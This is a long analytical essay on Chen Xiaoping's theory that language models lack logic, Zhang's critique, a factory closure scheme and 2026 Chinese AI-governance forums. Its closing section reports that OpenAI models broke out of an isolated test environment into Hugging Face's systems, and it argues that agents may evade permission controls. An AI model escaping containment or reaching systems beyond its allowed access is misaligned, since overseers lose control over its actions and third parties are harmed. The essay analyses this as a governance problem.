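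A model trained in this way still produces one token at a time, so Chen's axioms still fit it. But they would fit any program that assigns probabilities to next tokens. Their content came from the informal claim that the scores approximate associations in the training text, and reinforcement learning moves the scores away from those associations. Suppose that 60% of the texts in some corpus give 27 × 14 as 368 and the other 40% give the right answer, 378. Pretraining will give 368 the higher score. If developers then reward the model only for correct products, the score of 378 will rise above that of 368, although the corpus hasn't changed.

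Chen could count the new scores as correlation degrees too, but then the degrees would no longer measure how words go together in human writing, and they would imply nothing about what the model cannot do. If he keeps the statistical meaning, the theory describes only the base model. Either way, the theory alone cannot show that a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning lacks logic. This does not affect Chen's argument from open settings, which does not depend on the LC axioms.

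### Zhang's third position

Zhang accepts much of Chen's account but disagrees about what to call the result. She defines inference broadly, as reaching a conclusion from premises by some rule, and by this definition language models do infer. Human reasoning works top-down from general rules and unstated background knowledge, while models work bottom-up from the surface features of large amounts of text, and the two can complement each other.

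Zhang thinks models lack the ability to abstract a rule and apply it to new cases. People who see that 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5 give 2 ≤ 5 can apply the same pattern to any numbers. In a 2024 test she cites, models scored lower on school mathematics problems when Apple researchers changed the numbers, and up to 65% lower when the researchers added irrelevant information. She also cites the question of how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, and most models of 2024 got it wrong. Zhang suggests that people rarely write down facts like "Alice is her brother's sister" because they are too obvious.

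Zhang proposes three ways to strengthen the models. The first is to build classification into their foundations, so that they can distinguish an example (within a class) from an analogy (between members of a class) and a metaphor (across classes). The second is to add rules from natural logic, which works directly on the grammar of ordinary sentences. Under these rules, "all horse tails are animal tails" follows from "all horses are animals". The third is to add an external standard for judging whether an inference is reliable, because the models have none of their own.

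The proposal about classification is the least developed, and Zhang does not test it. Natural logic has sound rules, but a program has to know where they apply. For example, "a horse is in the barn" implies that an animal is in the barn, but "no horse is in the barn" does not imply that no animal is there. The external standard is the most promising of the three proposals because it doesn't require rebuilding the model. Zhang notes that her article mainly concerns models based on fairly pure correlation prediction, and that DeepSeek-R1 already goes beyond that. This makes her position easier to defend, but it applies to fewer of the models in use when the article appeared in May 2026.

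### Checked proofs and the always-correct standard

Mathematics already has an external standard in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean by combining a language model with the search and reinforcement learning used in the company's game-playing programs. After people translated the problems into Lean by hand, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, taking up to three days on some of them.

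This counts against Chen's claim that language models lack mathematical and logical ability. Chen could answer that search is brute force and Lean rejects every invalid step, so the combined system deserves the credit. But Lean only checks proofs, and a search through all possible steps would never finish, so something has to pick out the promising ones. A model that could not distinguish *p* from not-*p*, or satisfy several constraints at once, would have helped little with problems that hard.

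The result does not show that the language model inside AlphaProof is logically reliable, because it is Lean that guarantees the proofs are correct. Chen's older idea of closed settings fits the result fairly well. A proof in Lean is a closed setting because it states everything relevant explicitly and unambiguously, and a checker can supply as much feedback as developers can pay for. Chen's argument that nobody can collect enough training data applies only to open settings, so it gave no reason to think that models could not learn to prove theorems.

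Outside closed settings a model has no such checker, so Chen's always-correct standard is very hard to meet. The standard also has the drawback of treating 50% and 99.99% accuracy as the same failure. Chen defends it as the normal standard for software, which is fair for a sorting program. But he also says that industry needs either logical reliability *or* high trustworthiness, and he measures the second by accuracy. Better training can raise accuracy, so the argument about a difference in kind does not show that language models will never be accurate enough for a factory. Trials on the particular task would show whether they are accurate enough now.

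Models can also be better or worse at recognizing what they do not know. Zhao and colleagues tested something close to this with trap problems, where the right response is to notice that the question has no proper answer. o1-preview did so nearly twice as often as GPT-4 through the website, but hardly more often through the API. Neither model satisfies the axiom, which allows no exceptions. But both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the gap between them. Differences in training and settings more likely explain it. Declining to answer can also be a mistake. When Qin and colleagues gave ChatGPT a problem about a driver who turns back and gets stuck in traffic, it replied that nobody could work out his distance from home, although the answer is 45 miles.

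## What the theory implies for control, risk and governance

In the December 2024 paper, Chen proposes using the language model only to restate what the user wants and leaving all the reasoning to brute-force programs, instead of trying to make language models logical.

The proposal is for systems that each serve one branch of manufacturing. Such a system must be logically reliable, or at least highly trustworthy, and must satisfy the three knowledge axioms and the professional standards of its branch. General models often fail to meet those standards because their developers can rarely get the branch's own data.

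Chen sees two ways to build a system that meets these requirements. Researchers could change correlation prediction itself, or they could connect a language model to brute-force components such as planners and formal reasoners. Nearly all research uses the second approach, with mixed results. In a June 2024 study that Chen cites, a language model used external reasoning components to verify its answers. Accuracy reached 99.6% on one easy data set but only about 80% on several others.

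### Why ordinary language gets in the way

The two components are hard to combine because a brute-force program needs logically well-formed input, such as a formula, and neither people nor language models usually communicate in formulas.

Chen's example is Gowers's puzzle about a farmer crossing a river with two chickens, for which the model gave a minimum of five crossings instead of one. Nobody writes down that a farmer is a person and chickens are animals, because everybody knows it. But a planning program has only the facts in its input. If its rules allow persons and animals in the boat, and its input lists only a farmer and two chickens, it will find no way to get them across.

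So the puzzle shows well why brute-force programs fail on ordinary sentences, whatever led the language model to its wrong answer.

Chen adds that when a question contains hidden logical relations like these, the error rate of language models is at least 80%, and above 99% in some cases. This could be the share of puzzles the models got wrong, but it may instead measure how far off a single answer was. For example, if a model answers five crossings when one is enough, four of the five, or 80%, are unnecessary. If so, the figure doesn't show how often models fail.

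### The seven steps of closure

Chen's solution is to change the task until a well-formed description of it is possible. He gives the procedure in general terms, but a hypothetical factory that bakes painted steel brackets can illustrate it. The workers' rule of thumb is that thick brackets need to bake longer.

1. Closure. The engineers choose a fairly self-contained part of the business, the domain *D*, and create a standard language Σ that describes it without any uncertainty. In the factory, *D* is the oven. Σ has the terms "thin" (up to 3 mm), "thick" (over 3 mm and up to 6 mm), "short bake" (20 minutes), "long bake" (30 minutes) and "cured". The factory also installs a gauge that rejects brackets over 6 mm, because Σ has no term for them.
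2. Rebuilding the knowledge. The engineers write a knowledge base *K* in Σ. Every bracket is either thin or thick, and never both. A long bake cures both kinds, while a short bake cures only the thin ones. For any conditions *c* and any goal *g*, *K* must settle whether *c* ⊃ *g* ("if *c*, then *g*") holds.
3. The language model *M*. The engineers develop a model that always states goals and conditions correctly in Σ. If a worker asks, "Will the chunky ones be done after a short bake?", *M* should write "thick, short bake" as *c* and "cured" as *g*.
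4. The reasoning engine *B*. This brute-force program checks that *c* and *g* are compatible with *K*, then decides whether *c* ⊃ *g* holds. For the chunky brackets it does not.
5. Logical verification. Using automated proof tools, the engineers confirm that whenever *B* accepts *c* ⊃ *g*, every interpretation of Σ that makes *c* true also makes *g* true. (Chen presumably means every interpretation that fits *K*, since logic alone does not cure paint.)
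6. Domain verification. The engineers collect representative data to confirm that whatever *B* accepts unconditionally is true in the factory. For example, thick brackets really must come out cured after 30 minutes.
7. Service. A domain engineer, who knows both the trade and the system, confirms that *M*'s version of the request means what the user meant. Then the engine runs and the user gets the result.

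The compatibility check in step 4 is essential. A batch described as both thin and thick contradicts *K*, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so without the check the engine would approve any bake for that batch.

Step 3 requires *M* to write a grammatical sentence of Σ, which, by Chen's own argument, training cannot guarantee. Software can guarantee it by blocking, before each token, every candidate that would break the grammar of Σ and picking the highest-scoring one that remains. This changes only the third axiom of the LC theory and does not ensure that the sentence is the right one.

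Chen's precedent for closure is AlphaGo Zero, where replacing transition probabilities with average win rates was enough and the game stayed the same. A factory will usually need more extensive changes. Chen expects closure to change equipment, processes and the organization of production, so he calls it innovation rather than the application of existing technology.

Go also shows that closure alone does not make a program reliable. KataGo, an open-source program that learned much as AlphaGo Zero did, plays far better than any human. But in February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. KataGo had nothing like step 5, because nobody had proved that its moves were good.

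### What the scheme guarantees

If *B* accepts *c* ⊃ *g* and Σ can express this conditional as a goal, *B* accepts it unconditionally, so by step 6 it is true in the factory. The goal is therefore true whenever the conditions are. This is the main guarantee, which Chen calls domain reliability, and it gives him the first knowledge axiom, that whatever the system knows is true.

He gets the other two axioms from the requirement that *B* can always reach a decision. If a worker asks about a short bake but leaves out the thickness, *B* can't establish whether the brackets will be cured. The system can then report that the question is open instead of guessing, as a language model might.

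Chen also claims that the scheme makes the system controllable. People can follow the engine's reasoning step by step, but not how *M* arrived at its version of the request, so control over the task depends on the domain engineer's check.

Chen admits one gap. *M* may mistranslate the request, and the engineer may miss the error. Suppose a worker asks about "the small brackets", which are small in area but 5 mm thick. *M* writes "thin", the engineer approves it, and *B* correctly proves from that description that a short bake is enough, so the brackets come out soft. The engineer is most likely to miss such an error when the model is nearly always right, because people check less carefully when they rarely find mistakes.

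A second gap, which Chen does not mention, is in step 6. Even representative data are only a sample, and *K* can become false without anyone changing it, for example when the oven's heating element ages or the supplier changes the paint. Chen could reply that the domain was then not properly closed. That is true by definition, but it means that engineers have to keep closing the domain and can never be certain that they have succeeded. Chen rejects training methods for industry because they learn from limited data, but his own guarantee also depends on limited data, though much less heavily.

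The engine also has limits. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide every question in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", so Σ has to be simpler than full first-order logic. A program can easily handle four rules about brackets, but planning the work of a whole factory may take far too long, even if a program can do it in principle. Chen blames computational complexity for the failures of language models, but brute-force programs face it too.

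Many tasks cannot be closed, and Chen says nobody can guarantee logical reliability or the knowledge axioms for them. A home-help robot meets situations that no designer listed, and so does a model that answers letters or advises a patient. The guarantees therefore do not cover most uses of language models. Even for the factory, Chen's 2024 paper gives a design and an argument but no trial results.

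Chen may also restrict the model more than necessary. As with computer-checked proofs, *M* could propose the reasoning about the oven, and *B* would only check it. That would also be closer to the external standard Zhang recommends for judging inferences.

### Chen's statements on governance

Chen commented on the risks of AI well before he had the LC theory. In June 2019 he told Xinhua that people's discomfort with AI, or even pessimism about it, could not be neglected. He connected the theory with governance in the 2024 newsletter article on large models. His December paper cites that article and the formal 2023 paper for the finding that language models lack basic abilities such as counting and negation.

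On 25 July 2026 Chen spoke in Beijing at a forum on AI ethics and governance, part of the annual meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology. China News Service (2026) reported the four risks he listed and what he wanted done about them in *人工智能安全风险凸显*. Only some of these statements depend on his theory.

| Date | Statement | Does it rest on the LC theory? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Public unease about AI deserves attention | No, it came four years earlier |
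| December 2024 | AI-driven innovation will change industrial policy and even social governance | Indirectly, through the closure scheme |
| July 2026 | Production safety: opaque models combined with agents make risk constant and blur responsibility | Partly, since the theory says models are unreliable but does not deal with agents |
| July 2026 | Public safety: failures of smart infrastructure and runaway emergencies could cause disasters | No, other unreliable software could cause them too |
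| July 2026 | Livelihoods: an AI "productivity paradox" may divide society further | No, this is a claim about economics |
| July 2026 | Limited understanding: society's grasp of AI lags far behind the technology and worsens the other risks | No, though it fits Chen's call for a scientific explanation |
| July 2026 | Generative AI needs huge amounts of labelled data as well as computing power | No |
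| July 2026 | Generative AI must fit each field and comply with its rules | Mostly on the closure scheme |
| July 2026 | People must check the output where necessary | Yes, if models are logically unreliable |

Chen's remark about opacity can be reconciled with his claim that the theory had opened two of the three black boxes. Deciding who is responsible for an accident requires a causal explanation of a particular output, and the LC theory offers only a general account of how models work.

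The call for labelled data is harder to connect with the theory, because Chen had argued that more data could not give a model logic. But labelled data can teach a model the vocabulary and standards of a trade, which *M* needs in step 3.

Chen also told the forum that AI ethics should get AI to succeed in doing good (让AI做成好事) as well as keep it from doing harm. This continues the double mission he gave AI ethics before the theory existed. It also helps explain his interest in factories, where a ban on language models would prevent their errors but do nothing to help production.

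### Zeng Yi's alternative

Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at Renmin University of China, proposed a very different remedy at the same forum. He had been among the Chinese signatories of the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. He told Shen Qiusha (沈, 2023) of the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that six months would not be enough to think the risks through, but would be much better than no preparation. Unlike Chen's scheme, which concerns how industry should use existing models, such a pause concerns whether developers should build stronger ones.

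Zeng's diagnosis in 2026 was close to Chen's. He said that a model's behaviour reflects the statistics of internet text, not values the model has formed for itself. His team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models, from which he concluded that many risks were still hidden. That is possible, since tests can easily miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. But the models may also lack some of the other kinds, and we can't tell which is true from the count alone.

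Zeng wants to give models a cognitive architecture for perceiving themselves, taking another's point of view and experiencing empathy, so that they come to make their own moral judgements. Zeng would combine this with outside governance. Chen's scheme, by contrast, leaves the model as little to judge as possible.

The case for Zeng's approach is strongest where closure fails, as when a robot looks after a frail person and nobody can write down in advance everything that matters. A robot that cared about the person might cope with the unexpected. But engineers have no way to prove that a system feels empathy rather than just producing empathetic words, whereas they can prove that *B* follows its rules. Swindlers also need the skill of taking another person's point of view, so it makes a system safer only if the system cares about what that person thinks and feels.

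### Agents that pursue goals

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to carry out a task. Chen's 2024 paper gives a reason to doubt that language models could be good agents. Planning requires checking several constraints together, because the combined effect of the actions must meet a goal. Chen thinks correlation prediction cannot do this, and he concludes that language models lack goal-driven ability.

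Recent events have made this conclusion out of date. Shortly before the July forum, China News Service reported, OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had got out of control during an internal evaluation. They had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for open-source AI. Such a break-in requires a series of coordinated actions, which is what Chen means by planning.

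"Unreliability" is also the wrong word for this kind of harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems must have gotten many things right, and greater reliability would probably have made them better at breaking in.

At the forum, Chen said that production risks become constant, and responsibility unclear, especially when opaque generative AI is combined with agents' ability to act (执行能力). This is a sound point, because a wrong sentence on a screen does no damage until somebody acts on it, and an agent may do so at once. But it treats agents mainly as a way for errors to cause harm. An agent can also do harm without making any error, if its goal is bad or leaves out something people care about.

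Chen's closure scheme avoids this danger because it uses no agents. *M* restates the request, *B* answers it, and people decide what to do. Companies, however, are adopting agents. At a forum in Shanghai on 9 September 2026, an executive of the technology company Ant Group described a firm of 30,000 employees with 100,000 active agents, according to the *Southern Metropolis Daily* (2026) in *如何管行为、管关系？*.

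Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, made a diagnosis much like Chen's at the same forum. He said that natural-language instructions are inherently ambiguous, and cited research in which about 80% of prohibitions could be bypassed. He proposed controlling "non-deterministic intelligence" with "deterministic structure". One way to do this is to close an agent's permissions instead of its whole task. For example, software could let an agent read the oven's temperature log but not change the settings, whatever the agent concluded. Closing permissions is far easier than closing a task, and it works even for tasks that nobody can close.

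At the forum, the legal scholar Chen Liang argued that agents cannot bear legal responsibility because they cannot understand the consequences of their actions or control their own behaviour. He said responsibility should fall on whoever controls the system's goals, training and output checks, can prevent the risk, or profits from the agent's actions. Under Chen Xiaoping's scheme, the domain engineer who approved "thin" would be the obvious person to blame for the soft brackets. Chen Liang's standard would also make the company responsible, because it set up the system and profits from it.

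However, permissions work only if models cannot get around them. OpenAI's isolated test environment was a deterministic structure whose designers had tried to close off every way out, but the models found one. Unlike an oven, a capable agent may look for gaps in its description. Chen considered Go an open setting because the opponent's moves could not be known in advance, and the designers of a test environment similarly cannot know what a capable agent will do.
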